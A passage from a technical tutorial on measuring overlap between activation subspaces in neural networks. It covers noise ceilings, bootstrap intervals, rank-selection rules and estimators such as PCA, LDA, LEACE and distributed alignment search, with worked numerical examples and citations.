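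Unequal sample sizes can also make one context look like an outlier when all of them use the same direction. If two contexts have 16,000 activations each and a third has 1,000, the estimated overlap is 0.89 between the first two and 0.43 between either of them and the third.

For subspaces of equal rank, the projection 2-norm distance sin θₖ satisfies the triangle inequality, so the true distance between two subspaces differs from the observed distance by at most the sum of the two estimation errors. If the observed sine is 0.90 and each error is at most 0.25, the true sine is at least 0.40, which means the largest principal angle is at least about 24 degrees.

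This argument holds however the errors line up, but it is useful only when they are small. In the spiked example with 1,000 activations, each error has a sine of 0.73. The two sines add up to more than 1, and the sine of an observed angle can't exceed 1, so no observed angle could rule out identical subspaces.

### The split-half ceiling

A researcher can measure the effect of noise by estimating the same subspace twice, from separate halves of one context's data. The overlap between the two estimates is the split-half ceiling.

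1. Divide the activations into two halves at random, balancing the labels and keeping all activations from one document or prompt template in the same half.
2. Run the full estimator on each half, with the same rank.
3. Compute the overlap between the two subspaces.
4. Repeat with many random splits and average.

Documents stay whole, as in the label shuffle, because noise from one text in both halves would raise the ceiling.

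Each half has only half the data, so the ceiling is lower than the overlap between two full-sized samples. In the spiked example, splitting 1,000 activations into halves of 500 gives a squared cosine of 0.065 between the two estimated directions, compared with 0.21 for two samples of 1,000. The cleanest solution is to compare contexts using halves too, so that the observed overlap and the ceiling both come from samples of 500.

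When the estimator uses label averages and the noise is even across directions, the formula (2√c/(1 + √c))² can also convert a ceiling c measured on half-sized samples to its full-size value. In the weekday example, halves of 50 activations per day overlap by 0.66, which the formula converts to 0.80. This matches the direct calculation for two samples of 100 per day. For PCA near its threshold, the conversion is only rough, giving 0.17 from 0.065 when the correct value is 0.21.

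Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices*, avoid splitting. They derive the expected squared cosine between eigenvectors of two covariance matrices that come from separate samples of the same source. The formula uses only the observed eigenvalues, so the true covariance need not be known. They propose using it to test whether two samples share one covariance. The formula describes averages over many eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues, where each squared cosine is of order 1/d. It is therefore better suited to comparing whole covariance matrices than to comparing two weekday planes.

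Some of the disagreement between estimates can come from software. For large matrices, many programs use a randomised SVD, which multiplies the matrix by a few random vectors and works within the span of the results. Wang and Townsend (2026), in *Beyond Singular Value Gaps in Randomized Subspace Approximation*, find that the error of the basic single-pass version depends on all the singular values left out, so the gap is not the best guide to it. A long flat tail increases the error even after a clear gap. For singular values of 10 and 9 followed by 4,094 ones, their bound guarantees with 90 per cent probability only that the sine is at most 0.999, barely below its maximum of 1. A matrix of seven averages is small enough for an exact SVD, which avoids the problem.

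A high ceiling shows that an estimate is repeatable, but the estimate can still be wrong. Duchi and colleagues consider data where each point is a unit's own average plus noise, and the averages lie in a subspace that the researcher wants to find. If the noise is stronger in some directions, it can pull the top eigenvectors towards those directions, and it will do so in the same way in both halves of the data. In their extreme case, the noise varies only in the directions where the averages don't, and by just enough to make the covariance the same in every direction. No amount of data then reveals the subspace.

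Their solution needs at least two activations with the same average and independent noise, such as two sentences that mention the same day. For each pair x₁ and x₂, it uses x₁x₂^T in place of x₁x₁^T. Because the noise is independent, it cancels on average and leaves only the product of the averages.

### Dividing by the ceiling

If noise multiplies the overlap by a known factor, dividing by that factor recovers the true value. Psychologists have long used the same idea to correct correlations between unreliable tests. Let the estimates in two contexts have squared cosines a and b with their own true directions. The expected squared cosine between the estimates is ab times the true one. Two samples from the first context give a ceiling of a², and two from the second give b², so

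corrected overlap = observed overlap / √(ceiling₁ × ceiling₂).

For a context with 1,000 activations and another with 4,000, the table gives ceilings of 0.21 and 0.63, and the square root of their product is 0.37. If the observed overlap is 0.12, the corrected overlap is 0.33. Noise alone would not lower the overlap this far, but the contexts share more than the raw score suggests.

The correction is valid only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. In comparisons between layers they often aren't, because the residual stream carries much of a prompt's noise from layer 8 to layer 20. Estimates from the same prompts therefore share part of their error, and their overlap can exceed the ceiling. In Bun and colleagues' formulas for noise added to a matrix, the shared part of two correlated noises acts exactly like part of the true matrix. Estimating layer 8 from one half of the prompts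 and layer 20 from the other half removes this shared error.

Uneven noise has a similar effect even with separate prompts. If activation variance is concentrated in a few directions, the errors in both estimates tend to lie along those directions and so overlap. A rough correction is to subtract the chance overlap, computed from the data covariance, from both the observed score and the ceiling. With an observed overlap of 0.15, a ceiling of 0.21 and a chance overlap of 0.065, the ratio of score to ceiling falls from 0.71 to 0.59.

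For subspaces with several directions, the formula also requires the estimator to recover every direction equally well. Suppose each context has a plane with one strong and one weak direction, and their estimates have squared cosines of 0.95 and 0.2 with the true directions. The ceiling is (0.95² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.47. If the contexts share only one of the two directions, the true overlap is 0.5. When they share the strong direction, the observed overlap is 0.45 and the corrected overlap is 0.96, but when they share the weak one, the corrected overlap is only 0.04. Principal angles between the two halves reveal this problem, because one will be small and the other close to 90 degrees. It is then better to compare only the strong directions and draw no conclusion about the weak ones.

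A very low ceiling makes the correction unstable. If the ceiling is 0.02 with an uncertainty of 0.01, the corrected value for an observed overlap of 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. The only real remedy is to collect more activations.

### Bootstrap intervals for the angles

A ceiling shows how much noise lowers the overlap, but not how uncertain the observed angles are. Classical formulas are of little help. *Statistical inference for principal components of spiked covariance matrices* (2020) points out that earlier tests for eigenvectors and eigenspaces assumed far more samples than dimensions. The bootstrap replaces formulas with resampling:

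1. Within each label, draw documents with replacement until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Re-estimate the subspace in both contexts, with the same rank.
3. Record all the principal angles and the overlap.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times.

The usual interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded values, but it can be badly wrong for overlaps in high dimensions. Suppose two contexts have exactly the same weekday plane, and each estimate comes from 100 activations per day, as in the earlier example. The observed overlap is about 0.80. Resampling adds as much noise as the original sampling did, so the bootstrap overlaps centre on 0.66. They vary by only about 0.01, because noise over 4,096 dimensions averages out. The interval therefore excludes both the observed overlap and the true value of 1.

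Reflecting the bootstrap values around the observed one gives a better interval. Resampling lowered the overlap by about 0.14, so the original sampling probably lowered it by a similar amount. Adding this to the observed 0.80 gives 0.95 when calculated from unrounded values, which is much closer to 1. The reflected interval is still too narrow to include 1, so it is a better description of the variation between samples than of the true overlap.

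*Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA* (2021) uses the ratio of the covariance's effective rank to √n to check whether the bootstrap can be trusted. The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, and the bootstrap is more reliable when the ratio is small. In the spiked example, the effective rank is 4,101/6 = 684 and √n is 32, so the ratio is 22. If 100 of 4,096 directions hold 90 per cent of the variance evenly, the effective rank is 111, and the ratio falls below 1 only with more than about 12,000 activations. The result concerns eigenvalues, so it is only a rough guide for angles.

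Bootstrap intervals for individual angles are harder to interpret because the SVD sorts the angles. If two true angles are nearly equal, the smaller one in each resample can come from either pair of directions, so the interval for the "first" angle describes the minimum of the two. Near the PCA threshold, the estimated subspace can also include a noise direction in place of a true one in some resamples, which splits the recorded angles into two clusters. These clusters are visible in a plot of the bootstrap values but not in an interval.

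To compute a confidence interval for the split-half ceiling, a researcher should split the documents first and then resample within each half. If the resampling came first, copies of the same document could fall into both halves, so the two estimates would share noise and the ceiling would come out too high.

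## How the chosen rank changes the result

Collecting more activations reduces sampling noise but doesn't determine how many directions to keep, and that choice can reverse a conclusion even with unlimited data.

### Two toy reversals

Suppose two contexts in a 4,096-dimensional activation space share exactly two directions, which are the two leading components in both. All the other components of one context are perpendicular to those of the other. The squared cosines then add up to 2 at every rank from 2 upwards, so the projection overlap is 2/k:

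| k | Projection overlap | Smallest angle | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0° | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0° | 0.0024 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0° | 0.0122 |

A researcher who keeps two directions would conclude that the contexts represent the concept identically, and one who keeps 50 would conclude that they have almost nothing in common. The smallest angle is 0 at every rank, so it shows that the contexts share a direction but not how many they share. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the chance overlap at k = 50 is 0.065. At that rank, two contexts that share a plane would look less related than random subspaces.

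Keeping too few directions can hide a subspace that two contexts share. Suppose a concept varies along the same two axes in both contexts, with variances of 10 and 9 in the first context and 9 and 10 in the second. The first principal component is one axis in the first context and the other axis in the second, so the overlap is 0 at k = 1. At k = 2, both contexts give the same plane, so the overlap is 1.

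### Reversals in trained networks

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent processes. They predicted that the model would represent each process in its own two-dimensional subspace, perpendicular to the others. To find the subspaces, they varied one process at a time, subtracted the average activation for each setting of the other four and ran PCA. Training sharply reduced the overlap between processes, but only in the first two components. Keeping two components therefore supports the prediction, while keeping many more would obscure the evidence for it.

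Changes to a model's weights can also share a few directions and differ in the rest. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares the weight changes that different training methods produce, keeping ten directions for each of 144 attention modules. The median smallest angle between the changes from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and those from offline GRPO, a reward-based method, is 18.5 degrees, and the median largest angle is 76 degrees.

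Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, show that rank can also change what overlap appears to predict. They estimated a subspace for each of five categories of refused request, such as copyright violations, and deleted one category's subspace to see how the model's refusals in the other categories changed. Before computing overlap, they removed the directions most closely tied to the decision to refuse or comply, since every category shares those. They then varied how many decision directions they removed:

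| | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, mean overlap | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B, correlation of overlap with effect | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B, mean overlap | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, correlation of overlap with effect | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mean overlap | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
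| Gemma-2-9B, correlation of overlap with effect | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Sharma and colleagues deleted the original subspaces each time, so the effects are the same in every column and only the overlaps change. In Llama, overlap moderately predicts side effects if one direction is removed, but doesn't predict them if four are. The mean overlap barely changes, so checking only the mean would have missed this. Sharma and colleagues chose two directions because the first two components carry nearly all the variance related to the decision.

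### Variance thresholds

The most common rule keeps the fewest components that together explain a set share of the variance, usually 90, 95 or 98 per cent. It assumes that the concept accounts for most of the variance and that the remaining components are noise. But the rank then also depends on everything else in the activations.

Consider three layers of a 4,096-dimensional model that hold a concept in the same plane, with a variance of 10 along each of its axes. They differ only in the rest of their variance, and the rule is 95 per cent:

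| Layer | Other variance | Rank at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 directions with variance 0.01 each | 2 |
| B | 100 directions with variance 0.05 each | 77 |
| C | as in A, plus one unrelated direction with variance 500 | 1 |

The overlap scores for the same plane range from 0 to 1 across these layers. Layer B needs 75 background directions to reach the threshold, and the overlap between A and B is 1 because A's plane lies inside B's 77 dimensions. At layer C, the unrelated direction alone holds 96 per cent of the variance, and the overlap between A and C is 0. If another layer has the same variances as B but its own random background directions, its overlap with B is about 0.04.

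Scores at different ranks also have different chance values. In this example, the chance overlap is 0.0005 for two planes and 0.019 when one subspace has 77 dimensions. A plot of overlap by layer can therefore rise or fall because the rank changed. The overlap also depends on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 98 per cent, layer A's rank goes from 2 to 60, and its overlap with a similar layer that has different background directions falls from 1 to about 0.05.

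Averaging activations by label before PCA removes much of this background, and so does measuring only the variance related to the answer. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the second method in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new case to complete. At layer 30, they computed the cross-covariance between the activations and the vectors the model uses to score the correct answers. They kept enough singular vectors to account for 98 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values.

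They then tested how stable the resulting rank was. It fell from 69 to 61 as they used more examples for the estimate, and stayed at 61 or 62 for 150 to 210 examples. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to noisy directions that pass a strict cutoff in a small sample but are suppressed by more data. When they varied the number of examples in each prompt from 2 to 12, the rank stayed between 68 and 74 with no trend. They describe the rank as falling in a narrow band from 60 to 70 and say that the data don't determine a single true rank. Their main experiments used 73, slightly above that band.

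Even the small drop in rank from 69 to 61 changes the overlap. If two contexts share 40 directions and nothing else, their overlap is 0.58 at rank 69 and 0.66 at rank 61. A stable rank doesn't guarantee a stable subspace, because two perpendicular subspaces can both have 62 dimensions. The split-half ceiling directly tests whether the subspace is stable.

In a task where the model had to infer whether to translate into French or Spanish, the same 98 per cent rule gave 45 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B and 92 in Llama. Tang and colleagues also took the activation from a prompt with good examples and copied only the part inside the subspace to a prompt with misleading examples. This restored 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy in the relation task with 73 dimensions, but only 40.5 per cent in the translation task with 92. Copying the whole activation restored 72 per cent in the translation task. A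 subspace that covers 98 per cent of the cross-covariance can therefore miss much of what affects the answer.

Tang and colleagues also applied the rule separately at each layer and found that the subspace captured a growing share of the activation's length with depth. A larger subspace captures more length whatever directions it contains, so interpreting this growth requires knowing the rank at each layer.

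### Number of classes minus one

One rule gives a concept with c values rank c − 1, because the averages of c classes can span at most c − 1 dimensions around their common centre. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) defines concept subspaces this way, which gives a single direction for singular versus plural verbs. The rule is practical because it gives the same rank at every layer and in every context. It assumes that every contrast between classes matters and that the concept doesn't vary within a class.

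The first assumption makes the rank too high for weekdays, since the rule gives six dimensions and the weekday circle needs only two. If two contexts share only the circle's plane, their overlap at rank 6 is 2/6, or about 0.33. Estimating the subspaces from few activations causes the same problem, because noise fills any of the six directions without real signal.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares subspaces from probes, which are classifiers that read the answer from activations. It reports a mean principal angle of about 88.7 degrees for random subspaces of matched rank. This baseline is simple to check because the rank is low and fixed. Questions with four options have rank 3, and the formula for the mean cosine of random subspaces gives the same angle for rank 3 in 4,096 dimensions.

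### Permutation tests

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, keeps the components that are larger than chance would produce. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) sets out the version based on permutation:

1. Centre the data matrix, with one row per activation and one column per coordinate.
2. Shuffle the entries within each column separately, which keeps each coordinate's variance and destroys the correlations between coordinates. Repeat 19 times.
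3. Keep the first component if its singular value exceeds the largest first singular value from all the shuffles.
4. Compare the second component with the second singular values, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

With 19 shuffles and no real structure, the first component passes the test about 1 time in 20. The test assumes that correlated coordinates indicate a component worth keeping. In a language model, syntax, topic, position in the text and almost everything else produce correlated coordinates, so the resulting rank counts all detectable structure, not only the concept's. Shuffling the labels, as Kumar and colleagues did, makes the test specific to the concept.

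Large components can also hide small ones, an effect that *Deterministic parallel analysis* calls shadowing. A strong component raises the variance of the coordinates it contributes to, and shuffling preserves that variance, so the shuffled singular values rise too. In the earlier example of 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a concept direction of strength 5 passed the test because its sample eigenvalue was 10.9 and the noise reached 9.1. Adding an unrelated direction of strength 4,096, spread evenly over all coordinates, doubles each coordinate's variance. The shuffled eigenvalues then rise to about 18, and the test drops the concept direction although it has not changed.

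*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes deflation, a remedy that removes each accepted component from the data before testing the next.

Permutation ranks also depend on sample size, because more data makes weaker directions detectable. A context with more activations will therefore tend to get a higher rank, so comparing ranks is meaningful only when the contexts have equal sample sizes.

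### The largest spectral gap

One way to choose the rank is to stop where the eigenvalues fall most steeply. A researcher can find this drop by eye on a scree plot, which graphs the eigenvalues in order. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) credits the scree plot to Cattell in 1966. The Davis–Kahan theorem supports this choice of rank, because sampling error tilts a subspace less when the eigenvalue gap below it is larger.

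Choosing the rank at the largest gap between variances gives the best-determined subspace, but not always the right one. Suppose the variances are 100, 10, 9 and 0.5, and the concept lies in the plane of the second and third components. The largest difference is between 100 and 10, so the rule keeps only the first component and misses the concept completely. If gaps are measured by ratio instead, the rule keeps three components, because 9/0.5 is 18 and 100/10 is only 10. If the variances decline smoothly, there is no clear gap, and small changes in the data can move the cutoff a long way.

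### Best intervention accuracy

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of activation space so that swapping k of the rotated coordinates between two prompts changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts. A researcher can run the search at several ranks and keep the one with the highest interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that a 1,024-dimensional representation would in principle need 1,024 searches, one for each possible rank. It introduces Boundless DAS, which learns a mask over the coordinates together with the rotation, so that one training run also determines k. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also uses learned masks to avoid searching each rank separately.

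This rule assumes that the score has a meaningful peak, but many scores keep rising slowly. *Beyond Language* (2026) measures how well distances inside a subspace reflect which concepts the inputs express, and varies k from 1 to 17 in five models. The score is highest at k = 17 in all five. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 0.265 at k = 1, 0.354 at k = 5, 0.368 at k = 10 and 0.374 at k = 17. The rule would therefore select 17 dimensions, although ten reach 98 per cent of the best score. Choosing the smallest k within a tolerance of the best score, such as 2 per cent, is more stable, but the tolerance is another choice to report.

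Different interventions can also give different ranks. Sharma and colleagues deleted refusal subspaces of three ranks in Gemma-2-9B and measured the average change in the model's preference between refusing and complying:

| Rank | Change in the target category | Change in other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

Rank 1 is the most selective, rank 2 has the largest effect on the target, and rank 3 does more damage elsewhere than in the target category. Sharma and colleagues chose rank 2 as a compromise.

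In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) calls a subspace sufficient if the model still performs the task when only that subspace is kept, and necessary if deleting it reduces performance to near chance. In small transformers that learned modular addition, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable during long training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number that had to be deleted to destroy performance rose sharply, and the extracted subspaces grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. Schiffman's explanation is that the network spread redundant copies of the same computation over more directions. In the network's 128-dimensional residual stream, this growth alone raises the overlap expected by chance from 0.12 to 0.39.

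### A rank fixed before the run

The last option is to set k in advance and apply it everywhere. This removes differences in rank between contexts and prevents a researcher from trying several values and reporting the most striking result. It assumes that one k suits every context. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) fixes k at 8 to compare the subspaces that carry answers in two languages, with random rank-8 subspaces and rank-8 subspaces from independently trained models as baselines.

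*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) combines this approach with a variance threshold to compare how image networks represent two quantities at different stages of training. For AlexNet, it keeps one dimension for the first quantity and two for the second at every stage, which makes the geometry comparable across training. These dimensions cover more than 90 per cent of the relevant variance at most stages, but less than that at others.

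A fixed rank can still be too high. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) fixes k at 10 and reports an overlap of about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning. That is almost the same as the score in the toy example with two shared directions out of ten, but ten principal angles of 64 degrees would also give 0.19.

Comparisons within a study can also mix ranks. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) extracted directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one in Qwen2.5-14B, separately for four subject areas. At rank 4, the subspaces for different areas overlap by 0.513 on average, which is 657 times the chance value. The highest possible multiple is 1,280 at rank 4 but 640 at rank 8, so multiples of chance are not comparable across ranks.

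Nadaf then merged the areas into one rank-8 persona subspace, which overlaps a rank-8 subspace for writing style by 0.182. He concludes that persona overlaps itself 2.8 times as much as it overlaps style, above the threshold of 2 he had set beforehand. But this ratio compares a rank-4 overlap with a rank-8 overlap, and dividing by k doesn't make the two comparable. At rank 8, an overlap of 0.182 means the squared cosines sum to 1.46. If four directions from each subspace account for nearly all of that sum, their rank-4 overlap could be as high as 0.36, which would lower the ratio to 1.4. Computing both overlaps at the same rank would show whether the ratio exceeds 2.

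### Comparing dimensions instead of angles

Another check avoids angles altogether. For any two subspaces A and B,

dim(A + B) = dim(A) + dim(B) − dim(A ∩ B),

where A + B is the span of both together and A ∩ B is their intersection. If the separate dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the joint span, the difference is the number of shared dimensions.

Shai and colleagues compared the summed dimensions of their five processes with the dimension of the pooled data, defining dimension as the number of principal components needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance. After training, the separate dimensions added up to 14, and the pooled data had 12. They interpret this as approximate orthogonality. The check needs no choice of basis, and they report similar conclusions for thresholds between 90 and 99 per cent.

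Comparing the dimension of the pooled data with the sum of the separate dimensions has two weaknesses as a test for overlap. First, the dimensions can add up even when the subspaces are not perpendicular. Two planes with principal angles of 30 and 60 degrees together span four dimensions, so the comparison shows no overlap, although their overlap is 0.5. Second, a variance threshold merges only directions that are very close. If two lines carry equal variance and are θ apart, the smaller component of the pooled data holds (1 − cos θ)/2 of the variance. That exceeds 5 per cent once θ passes 26 degrees, so under a 95 per cent threshold, two lines with an overlap of 0.8 still count as two dimensions.

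Second, the pooled dimension can be smaller than the sum of the separate dimensions even when the subspaces share no directions. If one subspace is a line with variance 100 and the other is a perpendicular line with variance 1, each has dimension 1. The first holds 99 per cent of the pooled variance, so the pooled dimension is also 1. The gap between 14 and 12 could therefore reflect two shared dimensions or minor components that fell below the threshold after pooling. The check is most useful as a quick screen before computing the angles.

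### The overlap-against-rank curve

Since no rule is right for every concept, the safest report shows the overlap at every plausible rank:

1. Estimate both subspaces at a maximum rank K, keeping the directions in order.
2. For each k from 1 to K, compute the overlap between the first k directions of each.
3. Compute the chance overlap at the same k, preferably from the data covariance, and subtract it.
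4. Compute the split-half ceiling at the same k, subtract the same chance value and plot it on the same axes.

With PCA or an SVD, step 2 needs only one matrix product. If U and V hold all K directions, the overlap at rank k is the sum of the squared entries in the top-left k-by-k block of U^T V, divided by k. DAS has to be rerun at each rank, because its best four-dimensional subspace may not lie inside its best eight-dimensional one.

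In the first toy case, the curve is 1 at k = 2 and falls to 0.2 at k = 10. If the ceiling also falls to about 0.2, the other eight directions are noise that doesn't reappear even within one context, and the data give no evidence that the contexts differ. If the ceiling stays near 0.95, each context has eight reproducible directions that the other lacks. In the second toy case, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 between k = 1 and k = 2. A low ceiling at k = 1 would indicate that the first component is unstable.

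Multiplying the raw overlap by k gives the projection kernel, which can be plotted alongside it. The kernel never falls as k grows, and it levels off at the number of shared directions, which is 2 in the first toy case.

Shai and colleagues plotted overlap against k with a band from randomly initialised networks. This is a better baseline than uniformly random subspaces because it includes any overlap that comes from the architecture itself. The baseline also has to have the same rank as the subspaces being compared. Feucht and colleagues compared subspaces for different tasks with random subspaces of rank 16, twice the rank of their weekday subspace. This mismatch only makes the test stricter, but a baseline with too low a rank would make unrelated subspaces look similar.

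If a paper plots overlap against rank and highlights the rank with the largest excess over chance, each null draw should go through the same search over ranks, so that the observed maximum is compared with the maxima for unrelated subspaces.

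## How the estimation method changes the result

Two estimators can find different subspaces in the same activations, even at the same rank and with unlimited data. Some find the directions in which activations change with the concept, and others find the directions that best predict the concept. The two subspaces are the same when the rest of the variation in the activations is equally strong in every direction, but rarely otherwise.

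### Directions along which the concept moves activations

The simplest estimator is the difference between two class averages, δ = μ₁ − μ₂. With more than two classes, centroid PCA subtracts the overall average μ from each class average, or centroid, and keeps the leading left singular vectors of the resulting matrix.

A third method computes the covariance between the activations and the labels. Each label becomes a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of its class. The column of the covariance matrix for class j then works out as

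pⱼ(μⱼ − μ),

where pⱼ is the share of activations in that class. These columns are the centred class averages multiplied by positive numbers, so they span the same subspace. Keeping fewer directions can break the tie, because the covariance gives a rare class less weight.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear classifier can beat a constant guess only if the class averages differ. Hiding a concept from every linear classifier therefore requires deleting the whole span of the centred class averages, and deleting that span is enough.

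### Directions that read the concept out

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the directions with the largest ratio of variance between classes to variance within them. It returns the leading eigenvectors of Σ⁻¹Σ_b, where Σ is the covariance within classes and Σ_b is the covariance of the class averages. With two classes, it returns the single direction Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the class.

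Logistic regression, the usual probe, fits one weight vector per class and turns the resulting scores into class probabilities. The weight vectors span the concept subspace. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the ideal weights span the same subspace that LDA finds. In practice, researchers add a penalty on large weights, and a strong penalty pulls the weight vectors towards the plain differences between class averages.

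### A two-feature example

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the class difference is δ = (1, 0), and the covariance within each class is

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

Only the first coordinate depends on the concept, so δ is proportional to (1, 0). The read-out direction, Σ⁻¹δ, is proportional to (1, −0.9). The angle between the two directions is arctan 0.9, or 42 degrees, and their projection overlap is 0.55.

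The second coordinate contains no information about the concept on its own, but it shares most of its noise with the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first therefore reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.19, while the distance between the class averages stays at 1. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, a classifier is right 69 per cent of the time using only the first coordinate and 87 per cent of the time using the read-out direction.

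The penalty on probe weights affects the read-out direction. Adding 1 to both variances before inverting Σ, a standard form of regularisation, changes the direction to (2, −0.9), 24 degrees from the class difference. Two studies that train probes on the same activations with different penalties could therefore report different subspaces.

### LEACE and its oblique projection

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes a concept from activations while changing them as little as possible. It works in four steps:

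1. Subtract the mean and whiten the activations, a change of coordinates that gives them equal variance in every direction.
2. Project onto the span of the whitened label covariance.
3. Undo the whitening.
4. Subtract the result from the original activation.

The middle steps amount to multiplying by a matrix Q. Unlike the projector UU^T, Q is usually oblique, which means that it reaches the subspace at a slant. For two classes,

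Q = δw^T / (w^Tδ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Every output of Q is a multiple of the class difference δ, and the read-out direction w determines the size of that multiple. In the two-feature example, Q sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − 0.9x₂, 0). Erasing the concept therefore replaces x₁ with 0.9x₂, the best linear guess of x₁ from the other coordinate, whereas an orthogonal projection would set x₁ to 0. The mean squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for the orthogonal projection.

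The following table shows how accurately a linear classifier identifies the class from the part each method extracts and from the part it leaves behind.

| Method | Extracted part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Class difference, orthogonal projection | 69% | 50% |
| Read-out direction, orthogonal projection | 87% | 60% |
| LEACE, oblique projection | 87% | 50% |

Deleting the read-out direction leaves the class averages different along (0.9, 1), so the concept is still partly readable. Deleting the class-difference direction removes that difference, but the coordinate along this direction is a noisy measure of the concept. LEACE does well at both removing the concept and measuring it because it uses both directions.

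The phrase "the LEACE subspace" is ambiguous because it could refer to either set of singular vectors of Q. The left singular vectors span the class averages, as label covariance does, and the right singular vectors span the LDA read-out directions. A program that uses the wrong set would compute principal angles for the wrong subspace. According to *MidSteer* (2026), the two subspaces are the same for standardised data (zero mean and identity covariance), where LEACE reduces to erasing along the steering direction.

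The choice of projection also affects estimates of how much a model relies on a concept. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that deletes the span of the label covariance. They conclude that using the orthogonal projection alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech, because it damages other features too.

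### Distributed alignment search

The estimators above use only activations and labels. DAS, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, also uses the model's output. It starts from a hypothesis, written as a small causal program, about which intermediate values the network computes.

1. Run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, and record the activations h_b and h_s at the same layer and position.
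2. Replace the part of the base activation inside a k-dimensional subspace with the corresponding part of the source activation: h = h_b + RR^T(h_s − h_b), where the k columns of R are orthonormal.
3. Continue the base run from h, and compare the output with the output the program predicts after the same swap.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, keeping the model's weights fixed, and repeat over many pairs of prompts.

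Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a small network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and its answer is true when the units add up to more than 1.8. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), replacing p with its source value should make the answer true. But replacing the first hidden unit with its source value gives a sum of only 1.54, so the answer stays false. Undoing the rotation, replacing the first coordinate and then rotating back gives 1.88, which makes the answer true.

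A successful swap doesn't establish what a subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT that appeared to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search inside it recovered the identity of one of the words with up to 98 per cent accuracy, so they describe the subspace as storing the identities of both words. They also ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

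Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine what the training objective does to the direction that DAS returns. Suppose a swap changes the activation by Δ and the output changes in proportion to w^TΔ, where w is now the direction that the rest of the network reads. Swapping along a unit vector u changes the output by (w^Tu)(u^TΔ). This is largest when u lies exactly halfway between w and Δ, where it equals

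(w^TΔ + |w||Δ|)/2.

Swapping the whole activation changes the output by w^TΔ. Swapping along the best single direction changes it more, unless w and Δ are parallel. In the two-feature example, if the read-out direction is (1, −0.9), the best direction is 21 degrees from both the class difference and the read-out direction, and swapping along it has 1.17 times the effect of the full swap. Swapping along the remaining direction changes the output the opposite way, by 0.17 times the full swap's effect.

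Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this excess in real models. DAS with its usual cross-entropy objective, applied just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B on movie reviews, moved the answer three times as far as swapping the full activation. Training DAS to match the effect of the full swap instead removed most of the excess across fourteen models. Cross-entropy DAS also produced effects at sites inside the network where the full swap had no significant effect. Finding a DAS subspace at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer carries the concept, unless the full swap also has a significant effect there.

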